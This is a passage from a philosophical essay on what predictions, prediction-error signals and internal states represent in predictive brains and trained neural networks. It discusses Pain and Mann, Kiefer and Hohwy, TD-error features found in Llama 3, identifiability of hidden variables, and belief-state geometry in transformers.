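To see whether that claim explains anything, suppose two rats have the same model of their cages, and someone moves the lever in one cage. The rat whose model still matches its cage gets the food, and the other goes to the wrong place. Both sides can agree that the match explains the difference. Kiefer and Hohwy would call the match accuracy, while an enactivist could call it a good fit between animal and surroundings. The two sides disagree about whether a match that the animal uses is enough for truth or accuracy. Engineers' use of the word "representation" doesn't settle this, because,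 as Kiefer and Hohwy note, in machine learning it generally means an internal state that carries information.

### Combining structure and function

Pain and Mann think that a predictive brain needs both theories of content. On their account, the models in the hierarchy get their content from structural likeness, while the signals that pass between them get theirs from function. When a rat is about to press the lever, higher levels predict the sensations of pressing it, and lower levels adjust their priors to match. The prediction describes the lever as pressed, which is false at first, and it directs the rat to press it, which makes the description true. (Pain and Mann mention an alternative, on which the prediction is about the near future and was true all along.)

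A higher level can inform a lower one about the world, even though the lower level is closer to the senses. Pain and Mann compare the higher level to an analyst who never leaves the house and relies on letters from many forgetful servants. By combining the letters, the analyst can tell each servant something that the servant didn't know or has forgotten.

Pain and Mann use two theories because cognitive scientists explain different things with different notions of representation. In a 2009 experiment by Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen, monkeys judged which way a field of dots was moving and received a drink if they were right. They could also choose a safe option that always gave a smaller drink, about 80% of the full reward. As the researchers expected, the monkeys tended to choose the safe option when the judgement was harder. Pain and Mann think functions are well suited to explaining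 how signals in the monkeys' brains come to represent the value of these options, because rewards stabilise the behaviour.

Pain and Mann write for readers who already want to describe predictive systems as representing things, and set aside the dispute with enactivists. A more immediate problem for them is that two theories of content can give conflicting results. Facchin raises this problem against Wiese's proposal, which combines structural likeness with Eliasmith's statistical theory. If a state means *horse* on one theory and *cow* on the other, the disjunction problem returns. Pain and Mann mostly avoid this by applying the two theories to different vehicles. But the predictions come from the models, so if a model's state meant *horse* because of its structure, and the prediction it sent meant *large animal that accepts a halter* because of its function, Pain and Mann would still have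 to explain how the two contents fit together.

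## What do prediction-error signals in a trained neural network represent?

Pain and Mann apply their functional theory to both the predictions that travel down a predictive hierarchy and the errors that travel up it. Errors are a harder case because an error of +4 can occur with anything, as long as the system's prediction was 4 too low, whereas a state that means *horse* occurs mostly with horses.

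Artificial neural networks are well suited to studying prediction-error signals because researchers can read and change every value in them. But researchers use "prediction error" for four different things: the training loss, its gradients, the activity of special error units, and error-like features in networks that weren't designed to have them.

### From training loss to error units

Software outside the network calculates the training loss. For the network that gave the pen a probability of 0.6, the cross-entropy loss is 0.511 nats on an evening when the dog is in its pen. The network never receives this number. Adding 5 to every loss would not affect training, because training depends only on how the loss changes when the weights change.

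Gradients measure that change. The gradient for a weight or a unit is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight or the unit's activity increases. At the network's output, the gradient looks like an ordinary prediction error. The network turns a score for each outcome into a probability, and the gradient for each score is that probability minus 1 if the outcome occurred, or minus 0 if it didn't. The gradient is therefore 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for the pen and 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 for the walk.

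Further back in the network, gradients look less like prediction errors. Suppose a hidden unit contributes to the pen's score with a weight of 2 and to the walk's score with a weight of −1. Its gradient is 2 × (−0.4) + (−1) × 0.4 = −1.2, so raising its activity by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.012. Nothing predicted this unit's activity, so the −1.2 is not a difference between a predicted activity and an actual one. Training moves each weight a little against its gradient, but the trained network computes no gradients in ordinary use.

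A predictive-coding network, by contrast, contains units whose activity is itself an error. Rao and Ballard published an early example in 1999, which Wiese discusses. In their network, the activities of some units describe an image, and the connection weights serve as the model that interprets it. The error units calculate the prediction errors that pass up the hierarchy.

The barking dog example shows how such a network runs. The expectation is again 10 metres, the bark comes from 14 metres, and both have a variance of 1. One error unit compares the bark with the current estimate, and another compares the estimate with the expectation. At each step, the estimate moves by a quarter of the difference between the first error and the second.

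| Step | Estimate | Bark minus estimate | Estimate minus expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 11.75 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Settled | 12 | 2 | 2 |

The network settles on 12 metres, the answer Bayes' rule gave, without changing any weights. If it is still learning, it then adjusts its weights, typically in proportion to the remaining error times the activity of the unit that sent the prediction.

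Some predictive-coding networks have no active error units when in use. If the predictions run from the input towards the output and nothing fixes the output, each level can take its predicted value, so every error is zero. In the dog example, the errors persist because the bark and the expectation pull the estimate in opposite directions.

### Temporal-difference errors in a language model

Error-like signals can also appear in a network that nobody designed to have them. The best-studied kind comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward. In the method called Q-learning, the learner keeps a value Q for each action in each situation. Q is an estimate of all the reward that will follow, with later reward counting for less. After each action, the learner calculates a temporal-difference (TD) error,

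δ = r + γ max Q(next situation) − Q(action taken)

where r is the reward it received, γ is the discount on later reward, and max Q is the value of the best action now available. It then adds a fraction of δ to its old estimate. Suppose a learner values going left at 4. It goes left, gets no reward, and arrives somewhere with an action worth 10. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 9 − 4 = +5. A learner that considered only immediate reward would have an error of 0 − 4 = −4 after the same event.

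Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B, a language model that Meta trained to predict the next piece of a text. The model's weights stayed fixed during the experiments, so it could learn about a task only from the growing record of actions and rewards in its prompt.

In one task, Llama chose left or right to enter a state called Apple or Orange, which brought no reward, and then chose left or right again for a reward. It completed 100 experiments of 30 rounds each, with random choices in the first seven rounds to help it explore. It earned significantly more than chance and often found the best policy, whereas a version with 8 billion parameters stayed near chance. A Q-learning model predicted Llama's choices better (total surprisal 2,729) than a model that considers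 only immediate reward (2,864).

Each of Llama's 80 blocks of layers outputs a list of 8,192 numbers at each point in a text, and a single concept may be spread over many of them. Demircan and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared these features with the Q-learning model's TD errors. The best-matching feature, in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58. Its activity jumped, as a TD error does, when they changed the rewards or the effects of the actions halfway through.

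A correlation of 0.58 means a straight-line relation accounts for about a third of the variation. It was also the highest among many features, so part of the match may be luck. The interventions are better evidence. When Demircan and colleagues set the feature to zero before each choice, Llama did significantly worse and behaved less like a Q-learner. Zeroing the feature least correlated with TD errors didn't have this effect, but that feature may have been doing little of anything, so an equally active feature would have been a fairer control. When they held the TD feature at −10, later features matched both the Q-values and the TD errors less well.

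In another task, Llama's prompt contained a record of a Q-learning agent moving through a grid of 25 squares towards a goal, and Llama predicted the agent's next move. It predicted better when the record contained the true rewards than when the researchers had replaced them with random ones. Removing four features whose correlation with the agent's TD errors was at least 0.75 made Llama's predictions significantly worse, while removing four control features had little effect.

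The remaining task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk among named points, arranged in three groups of five, and predicted the next point. A learner can use TD errors here to estimate how often it will visit each point in future. The best feature had a correlation of 0.60 with these TD errors, but no feature correlated above 0.18 with the surprisal of the next point under a model that only counted transitions. Removing the best feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Most points had four neighbours, so even a perfect predictor would usually be right only about a quarter of the time.

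These results make it plausible that Llama has signals that work something like TD errors. Demircan and colleagues caution that they studied only one language model, trained a separate set of autoencoders for each task, and don't know which mechanism in Llama produces the features.

### Why covariance suits error signals badly

An error of +4 occurs when the bark sounds like one from 14 metres and the system expected 10, but also when it sounds like one from 54 metres and the system expected 50. So the error isn't a sign of any particular distance. The same input can also produce opposite errors. A bark from 14 metres gives +4 if the system expected 10 and −4 if it expected 18. Similarly, *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* explains that a given reward produces a positive error after a small prediction and a negative one after a large prediction.

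The mismatch gets worse as a system learns. Suppose the dog is usually about 10 metres away in the evening and about 50 in the morning, and that the system knows the time of day. These four cases are equally common:

| Time | Heard distance | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Evening | 14 | 10 | +4 |
| Morning | 46 | 50 | −4 |
| Morning | 54 | 50 | +4 |

The error and the prediction have zero covariance and zero mutual information, because errors of +4 and −4 are equally likely whatever the system predicted. The error correlates only weakly with the heard distance (0.2). Yet most people would say that an error of +4 means the prediction was too low.

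The zero is no accident of the numbers. Let ε be the error of a predictor that makes its average squared error as small as possible, and let Z be anything it used. If we corrected the prediction by adding a small multiple a of Z, the average squared error would become

E[(ε − aZ)²] = E[ε²] − 2aE[εZ] + a²E[Z²]

If E[εZ] were not zero, a small value of a with the same sign would lower this total, because the last term shrinks faster than the middle one as a approaches zero. But the predictor is already the best possible, so E[εZ] must be zero. The same argument with Z = 1 shows that the average error is zero, so the covariance, E[εZ] − E[ε]E[Z], is also zero. If the predictor is the best of *all* formulas, not just the linear ones, its error has zero covariance with every function of its inputs, including its own prediction.

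A system that hasn't yet learned to use the time of day might always predict 30 metres, with errors of −24, −16, +16 and +24. The correlation between its error and whether it is morning is 0.98. As the system learns, it uses this correlation to improve its predictions, which removes the correlation. So if covariance fixed content, the error would represent the time of day before learning but not afterwards.

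Mutual information doesn't give a better answer. If the dog wanders more in the morning, so that the errors are ±8 then and ±4 in the evening, the error and the time of day still have zero covariance, but their mutual information is 0.693 nats because the size of the error reveals the time. Few people would conclude that an error of +8 represents the morning. KL divergence can lose the sign of the error. For two bell curves with the same variance, it depends on the square of the difference between their centres, so it is the same for +4 and −4, although the estimate should go up in one case and down in the other.

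A defender of covariation can reply that the error covaries perfectly with the difference between input and prediction, but this brings back the distance problem. Suppose the system predicts that a dog is 10 metres away, and it is, but the wind muffles its bark so that it sounds 14 metres away. The error is +4. This is correct if it represents the difference between the actual and predicted sounds, but wrong if it represents how much farther away the dog is than predicted. The error will always covary more closely with the difference in sound, so on a covariation theory it could be wrong only if the system did the subtraction incorrectly.

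### Three accounts of what an error is about

On Wiese's account, the core mathematical contents of predictive processing include errors, estimates, predictions and precisions. In the dog example, the mathematical content of the error is the number 4. This limits what else the signal could represent. Wiese points out that it would be wrong to describe a cash register as doubling the price of the first item, even when a sale consists of two items at the same price, because the register adds. Similarly, it would be wrong to describe the error unit as representing a distance of 14 metres, because the unit subtracts. Its activity would be the same for a bark from 54 metres if the predicted distance were also 40 metres greater.

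These limits still allow many interpretations. Engineers have long used prediction errors in Kalman filters, which combine a running estimate of something, such as a position, with noisy measurements of it. The philosopher Rick Grush's theory of how the brain models its own body uses them too. So the same subtraction can concern a dog, an arm or a ship. Wiese thinks that more detailed models will rule out more interpretations, but that current models of predictive processing are too general to derive cognitive contents from mathematical ones. He leaves open whether anything objective determines which of the remaining interpretations is correct.

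Pain and Mann give a more definite account, in which the lower of two neighbouring models in the hierarchy sends the error and the higher one uses it to improve later predictions. They say this works because the size of the signal corresponds to how inaccurate the earlier prediction was. So the signal's descriptive content is that the prediction was off by a certain amount, and its directive content is to revise the model or change the world.

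Pain and Mann don't consistently treat errors as representing a discrepancy. In the example of the person who wakes and sees a sinister figure, they give both the predictions and the errors the content "there is a sinister figure", which isn't a discrepancy. They also describe the discrepancy in one place as between a prediction and the state of affairs it predicts, and in another as between predicted and actual sensory input. The muffled bark example shows that these can differ. The second description fits the mechanism better, since the receiver can correct its prediction of the sound whether or not the sound is a good guide to the dog.

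Pain and Mann build on Shea (2012), who argued in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* that certain error signals in the brain represent other representations. His evidence comes from dopamine-releasing neurons, which Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded in monkeys that had learned to expect juice about a second after a cue. The neurons fired more when juice arrived without the cue. When the cue came first, they fired more at the cue and didn't respond to the juice. When the cue came but the juice didn't, their firing dropped when the juice was due. This pattern fits the difference between actual and expected reward, not reward itself.

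Shea's test is whether a signal's correctness depends on the content of another representation. Being about the representation isn't enough. "The gauge reads ten litres too high" passes because it is about what a fuel gauge represents, whereas "the needle is red" is only about the gauge itself. Shea thinks reward prediction errors also pass. On his account, their indicative content is that the brain's estimate of the average reward for an action differs from the reward just received, and by how much. Their imperative content is to revise the estimate up or down in proportion.

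In Shea's case, the brain keeps one number for each action, the expected reward. Pain and Mann's hierarchy contains whole models, so they take the error to be about the prediction, not the model that produced it. The distinction matters because even a perfect model of the dog's habits will make many predictions that are off by 4 metres. Shea's claim also has stronger evidence, since neuroscientists have found reward prediction errors in the brain, while Pain and Mann say it isn't settled whether the brain contains a predictive hierarchy.

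### Do errors only drive updates?

On a simpler view, an error signal in a network causes changes but has no content, so it cannot be false. An error unit subtracts one activity from another, and the result raises or lowers a third. Similarly, the float in a cistern opens a valve in proportion to how far the water has fallen below a set height, and the tank refills. Few people think the valve's position represents a shortfall.

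One reply is that a faulty error signal leads to a predictable mistake. Suppose a defect adds 3 to every error. The estimate then stops changing only when the average of e − m + 3 is zero, so if the barks come from 14 metres away on average, it settles at 17. We can explain why the system places the dog 3 metres too far away by saying that its error signal overstates each error by 3. The sceptic can give the same explanation by saying only that the signal is always 3 higher than the difference between two activities. Whether that version leaves anything out depends on whether the activities have content. If the estimate of 17 metres is about the dog and is false, it is natural to call the signal that produced it mistaken too.

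*Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* goes further and argues that such comparisons, which check representational vehicles for discrepancies, explain how satisfaction conditions arise. It says that denying this would be as silly as denying that rules of proof are constrained by truth. A rule of proof operates only on the shapes of formulas, yet it leads from truths to truths. Logicians can show this only after they have interpreted the formulas. The analogy with proof is therefore a good answer to someone who accepts that estimates have content and doubts only that errors do. A sceptic about both can reply that the cistern also checks for a discrepancy.

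### Which account fits which signal?

What a signal could be wrong about depends on what produces it and what uses it, and the four kinds differ in both.

| Signal | Producer | User | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Software that compares outputs with labels | People who monitor the training | A wrong label |
| Gradient | Software that traces the loss back through the network | The procedure that changes the weights | A wrong label or a fault in the calculation |
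| Error unit | Units that subtract a prediction from an activity | Units that hold the estimate | A fault in the subtraction and perhaps a misleading input |
| TD feature in Llama | An unknown mechanism in earlier layers | Later layers, to judge by the interventions | A mismatch with the difference between Llama's own estimates |

Like the fuel gauge, the training loss has only derived content, because engineers read it as a measure of how well the network predicts. If someone records that the dog was out when it was in its pen, the loss is 0.916 instead of 0.511. The 0.916 is the correct loss for the label but a misleading measure of how well the network predicted where the dog was. Nothing inside the network uses the number, so on a functional theory it isn't one of the network's own representations.

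The view that errors only drive updates is most convincing for gradients. Designers gave gradients the job of changing weights, which would be enough for directive content on Pain and Mann's theory. But a gradient at a hidden unit doesn't clearly pass Shea's test. The −1.2 is the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's activity, and software can calculate it without anyone knowing what, if anything, the unit represents. At most, it concerns the accuracy of the network's output. The gradient at the output is a better candidate for passing the test, because it is the difference between a stated probability and what happened.

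Pain and Mann's account was made for error units and fits them well, but an error above zero doesn't mean that the system should revise its estimate. When the dog network settles, one error unit still has an activity of 2 that calls for a higher estimate, and the other has an activity of 2 that calls for a lower one. The two cancel out, and 12 metres is the best estimate the system could have. What the system should do also depends on precision. Wiese cites Hohwy's suggestion that delusions arise in people who expect their senses to be noisier than they are and therefore give errors too little weight. In such a person, the error may correctly represent the size of a discrepancy without causing the revision it should.

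Llama's TD features are the hardest to judge. Even their mathematical content is uncertain, because nobody has traced a subtraction that produces them. It is also unclear whose expectations they concern. In the grid task, Demircan and colleagues compared them with the errors of the agent Llama was observing. A feature might represent how far off that agent's expectation was, or it might correct Llama's own estimate of each move's value. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by giving Llama information the agent lacks, such as that the goal has moved.

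The interventions show that later layers depend on the features, which is part of what a functional theory requires. They don't yet show that the features have the imperative content Shea describes. If a TD feature's content is that an action's value should go down, then holding the feature at −10 should lower Llama's estimate for that action in particular, and holding it at −5 should lower the estimate about half as much. Demircan and colleagues report that later features match the Q-values less well after the intervention, which could also happen if the intervention simply disrupted the computation. A functional theory would also require evidence that training favoured the features because they carry errors. Demircan and colleagues suggest that TD learning may help a model predict text by giving it a more general picture of the situation, but this is a hypothesis.

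An error signal can represent the inaccuracy of an estimate only if the estimate already has content. Pain and Mann consider the objection that this order is backwards, because in their hierarchy the errors make the models accurate. They reply that keeping a representation accurate is different from giving it content, and that a model gets its content from its resemblance to the world. They suggest that a brain could have such models before its first error signals because it is born with some structure that loosely resembles its surroundings. Most artificial networks start with random weights and have no such structure. On Pain and Mann's account, the first errors in a predictive-coding network that starts this way cannot represent inaccuracy. They only change the weights, and they can become representations only once the states they correct represent something.

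## Does accurate prediction fix what a trained network's internal states represent?

Kiefer and Hohwy's account of learning depends on their claim that different networks of causes almost never predict the same input. They concede that this could happen, but call the chance in real cases "negligible even if intelligible". Researchers can test this claim by building or training many artificial networks on the same data and comparing their internal states.

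### Different causes, same input

Suppose a model explains the sounds at a microphone by two hidden causes, the dog's distance z₁ and the strength of the wind z₂. Measure each in units of its own standard deviation from its own average, and assume that they are independent and follow bell curves. Now define two new variables:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables u₁ and u₂ each have a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. So they are also independent and follow the same bell curves as z₁ and z₂. Another model could treat u₁ and u₂ as the causes, compute z₁ and z₂ from them, and then generate sounds as the original model does. The two models predict the same distribution of sounds, yet neither u₁ nor u₂ stands for distance or wind. Infinitely many other mixtures of z₁ and z₂ would also give models with the same predictions.

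In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Many researchers had hoped that networks could learn "disentangled" representations from unlabelled data, for example with one variable for an object's shape and another for its colour. Locatello's team showed that for any set of two or more independent hidden variables, infinitely many alternative sets mix those variables thoroughly and fit the data equally well. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and training settings often affected disentanglement more than the method did. Without labels, there seemed to be no way to identify the well-disentangled models.

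The chance of a rival set of causes is not negligible unless we restrict which models are allowed. We could, for example, prefer models with fewer connections. If the system also has a wind gauge, the original model needs only one connection to it, from z₂, but the rival needs two. A brain might favour the original because connections take energy to maintain. But both models predict the input equally well, so that preference comes from how the brain is built.

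Later researchers looked for conditions that make the hidden variables identifiable, meaning that the data's distribution determines them, apart from harmless changes such as a change of units. Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved in 2020 that hidden variables can be identifiable if the system also observes something, such as the time of day, that changes their distribution in a suitable way. Suppose the wind has a variance of 1 at night and 4 by day. By day, u₁ and u₂ each have a variance of (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so their correlation is −0.6. A model whose causes have to be independent at each time of day can therefore use z₁ and z₂ but not u₁ and u₂.

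This helps only if the real causes are independent at any given time of day. If the dog stays close to the house when it is windy, the causes aren't independent, and the rule would exclude the correct variables.

### What identical predictions determine

Many networks learn to predict a label or the next word instead of their whole input. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study a family of such networks that includes the language model GPT-2 and many image classifiers. The network turns an input x into a list of M numbers, the embedding f(x). It also has a list of M numbers for each label y, the unembedding g(y). To score a label, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and it then turns the scores into probabilities:

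p(y|x) = exp[f(x)·g(y)] / Σ exp[f(x)·g(y′)]

where the sum is over all the labels y′. If two of these networks give the same probabilities for every input, how similar must their embeddings be? Choose one label, y₀, for comparison. The formula implies that

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)]

The left-hand side is the same for both networks, so the right-hand side must be too. Take M other labels and make the differences g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a matrix L, with L′ as the corresponding matrix for the other network. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and if L has an inverse,

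f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ f′(x)

A single matrix converts every embedding in one network into the corresponding embedding in the other. This requires more labels than embedding dimensions, and labels and embeddings that vary enough to use all of those dimensions. GPT-2 could easily meet the first condition, since it has about 50,000 possible next tokens and its embeddings have at most thousands of dimensions.

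This supports Kiefer and Hohwy's view. If two of these networks make identical predictions, their last representations before the output can differ only by a linear change that the unembeddings can compensate for. But two separately trained networks almost never make identical predictions.

### What nearly identical predictions leave open

Nielsen and colleagues prove that the result fails if the predictions are very close in KL divergence but not identical. For example, suppose two networks classify pictures of horses, cows, trucks and ships using two-dimensional embeddings. In both networks, the four unembeddings have length ρ and point a quarter-turn apart. Their order around the circle is horse, cow, truck, ship in network A and horse, truck, cow, ship in network B. Each picture's embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as the unembedding of the correct label.

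For a picture of a horse, network A gives a score of ρ to horse, 0 to cow and ship, and −ρ to truck. Network B gives the same scores with cow and truck exchanged. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities is

ρ(1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ))

and it is the same for pictures of the other three classes. As ρ grows, both networks become more confident and the divergence shrinks:

| ρ | Probability of the correct label | KL divergence (nats) | Distance between the scores |
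|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.129 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 0.9998 | 0.001 | 12.7 |

The embeddings stay fixed throughout, and no linear transformation turns one set into the other. In network A, truck points in the opposite direction from horse. A linear transformation would keep them opposite, but in network B the opposite of horse is cow.

KL divergence barely reflects this difference because it weights each log ratio by a probability. If a label has a probability of 0.0001 in one network and 0.000001 in the other, the log ratio is 4.6, but it adds only about 0.0005 nats to the divergence.

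Nielsen and colleagues use the same kind of rearrangement in their proof. They also simulated a pair of networks and measured how similar their embeddings were using the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if each set of embeddings is a linear transformation of the other. As the unembeddings grew from length 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001 nats, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. A corollary is that if each input in a training dataset has only one label, two networks can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect loss and still have embeddings that are far from linearly equivalent.

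### Retrained image classifiers

A proof that such networks exist doesn't show that training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues therefore trained a standard image network ten times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a different random seed each time. They limited the embeddings to two dimensions so they could plot them. Truck images were embedded between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18 nats, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55.

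Nielsen and colleagues describe this pair's distributions as close, which is doubtful. The KL divergence was 1.13 nats in one direction and 1.12 in the other, almost as much as either network's test loss. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of only 2.30. The experiment shows that networks with different internal arrangements can perform equally well, but not that the KL divergence between them can be tiny.

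In all ten networks, automobiles were next to trucks and cats were next to dogs. Airplanes were next to birds in only five networks, and in four of the other five, frogs lay between them. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that some classes look so similar that separating them would harm performance, while the others can go in several equally good places.

For example, suppose a blurred picture is equally likely to show a horse or a cow. Network A can place it halfway between the two, giving each a probability of nearly 0.5. In network B, horse and cow are opposites, so their scores are equal only if both are zero. One of the other two labels then scores at least zero, so horse and cow can't have more than 0.25 each. On such pictures, the KL divergence of network B from network A is at least about 0.69 nats. If the data contain enough of these pictures, training will favour network A's arrangement.

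Accurate prediction therefore determines a relation between states when some of the data depend on that relation. Kiefer and Hohwy's claim is more plausible for an animal that often meets ambiguous cases than for a network given only clear ones.

Nielsen and colleagues also trained networks of five widths, with twenty random seeds per width, to classify points on a plane. The wider networks had more similar embeddings on average and varied less.

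### A stricter measure of closeness

If a small KL divergence between two networks' predictions doesn't guarantee similar representations, a small value of some other distance might. Nielsen and colleagues propose a distance based on log probabilities. They divide each network's log probabilities by a measure of how much they vary, subtract one network's from the other's, and take the standard deviation of the result. The distance is the largest such standard deviation over labels and over a selected set of inputs, with two small terms for differences in scale. Unlikely labels count as much as likely ones.

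If this distance is at most ε, a certain measure of dissimilarity between the representations is provably at most 2Mε, where M is the embedding dimension. The dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so with two-dimensional embeddings the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25. A small enough distance between predictions therefore guarantees similar representations, but the distance for the CIFAR-10 pair was about 1.55, far too large for that guarantee.

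In a later paper, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler measure, the root mean square distance between the two networks' scores. (This is the last column in the table for networks A and B, and it rises while the KL divergence falls.) They show that KL divergence does limit this distance if neither network ever gives a label a probability below some τ:

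(distance between scores)² ≤ [4(log τ)²/τ] × KL divergence

If τ is 0.001, the factor in square brackets is about 190,000, so even a KL divergence of 0.01 nats guarantees only that the squared distance is below about 1,900, a bound that is useless in practice.

The paper also tests what happens when a student network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a teacher network. The pictures were synthetic images of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. The teachers learned both the class and the attribute. Some students learned by minimising the KL divergence from their teacher's probabilities, and others by matching its scores. Nielsen and colleagues then checked whether a linear classifier could recover the attribute from the student's embedding:

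| Network | Accuracy on class | Accuracy on attribute | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | not applicable |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute score differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared score differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute at random would give about 0.03. The students trained on KL divergence named the bird as well as their teachers did, but a linear classifier could recover almost no information about the crest from their embeddings.

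On these images, the students trained to match scores also had a lower KL divergence from their teachers than the students trained to minimise it. The experiment therefore doesn't compare students with equal KL divergences, and part of the difference may come from how well each kind of training worked. The information may also have survived in earlier layers or in a more complicated form. Still, the result shows that knowing a network classifies an image correctly tells us little about what else its final representation contains.

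### Transformers that track hidden states

A classifier has to predict only labels, whereas the system in Kiefer and Hohwy's theory has to predict a rich stream of input. The best evidence for their theory comes from networks that predict sequences. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from artificial processes with known hidden states.

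One of their illustrations is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Its hidden state is which of the three comes next. An observer who joins at an unknown point starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and updates by Bayes' rule after every digit. Suppose the first digit is a 1. A 1 is certain if a 1 was due, has a probability of one half if the random digit was due, and is impossible if a 0 was due. So the probability is now 2/3 that the random digit comes next and 1/3 that a 0 does. Continuing in this way gives:

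| Digits so far | 0 is due | 1 is due | Random digit is due | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next digit but not for the one after it. After 0, 1, the digit after next is always 0. After 1, 0, it is 1 three times out of four.

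Each row is a posterior over hidden states, and one can plot it as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For a different three-state process, Mess3, the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol of this process and recorded its residual stream, which in this network is a list of 64 numbers passed from layer to layer. They then found the linear formula that best converted these numbers into the correct posterior, and its outputs formed nearly the same fractal.

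A linear formula with 64 inputs might produce the fractal by chance, so Shai and colleagues ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A formula fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the posteriors, so that each activation was paired with the wrong one, a formula fitted to the shuffled pairs placed every activation near the centre of the triangle.

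Another process, RRXOR, produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible posteriors, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Shai and colleagues could not find the full arrangement of posteriors in the last layer, but they found it when they combined the activations of all the layers. The distances between the correct posteriors accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between the network's states, while the distances between next-digit predictions accounted for only 31%. So the transformer kept distinctions that made no difference to its next output. Shai and colleagues explain that such distinctions can disappear before the last layer because that layer only has to supply the next prediction.

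These transformers received no information about the hidden states, yet their activations came to match the posterior over those states. This is close to what Kiefer and Hohwy predict. In their terms, q approached the correct posterior for the actual process, so both the internal and external measures were low.

The hidden states in this comparison, however, come from the researchers' description of the process, and other descriptions generate the same sequences. Suppose we replace the state "0 is due" with two states that behave identically, and a coin toss decides which occurs. The best posterior then gives each of them half of the old state's probability. After 1, 0, for example, the posterior is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 0) instead of (1/2, 1/2, 0). A linear formula can also do this halving, so the transformer's activations would match the four-state description just as well as the three-state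 one.

The sequences determine which histories lead to different futures, and a network that predicts every digit as well as possible has to distinguish those histories somewhere in its internal states. But the sequences don't determine whether the digits come from a traffic light or a dog's daily routine, or anything about hidden causes that never affect the input.

### Do networks converge on one picture of the world?

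In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue that different networks are developing similar representations. If accurate prediction did not constrain a network's representations, one would expect them to vary widely between networks. Landau and Keren describe the evidence for this convergence in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) and criticise the conclusion Huh and colleagues draw from it.

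Huh and colleagues compare networks by kernel alignment. For each pair of inputs, they calculate how similar the two inputs' representations are in each network. Two networks are aligned if the same pairs are similar in both. Alignment increased as networks became larger and more capable, even between networks with different architectures and between image and text networks. They suggest that the networks are all approaching a model of the same underlying reality.

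The choice of measure affects how strong the convergence looks. Nielsen and colleagues note that Huh and colleagues found only limited convergence with standard linear measures, but stronger alignment when they checked whether each input had the same nearest neighbours in both networks.

Networks' internal states can also appear aligned by chance. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of possible chance correlations increases with the size of the networks. In an extreme case, where two networks each produce 50 random numbers for each of 50 pictures, a linear formula can almost always convert one network's numbers into the other's perfectly, although neither set has anything to do with the pictures. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for size, many of the reported alignments disappeared. More modest, local similarities remained, which they call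 an "Aristotelian" result.

Landau and Keren argue that even genuine alignment would not show what the networks represent, because of the disjunction problem. Suppose two networks each have a state that occurs for horses and for cows on dark nights. They treat the same pairs of pictures as similar, so they align perfectly whether the state means *horse* in both networks or *horse or cow on a dark night* in both. If it means *horse*, the networks' shared mistakes about cows contribute to their alignment.

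This objection is convincing against the claim that alignment reveals the structure of reality. Landau and Keren allow a more modest reading, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. Genuine alignment would support this reading and would be some evidence for Kiefer and Hohwy's expectation that different learners end up with similar structures. But alignment is a measure of how similar networks are to one another, so two networks with the same wrong model of the dog behind the barn would also be aligned.

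### From information to use

Researchers often look for a property inside a network with a probe, a small classifier trained to read the property from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the layer has mutual information with the property, but not that the network uses this information.

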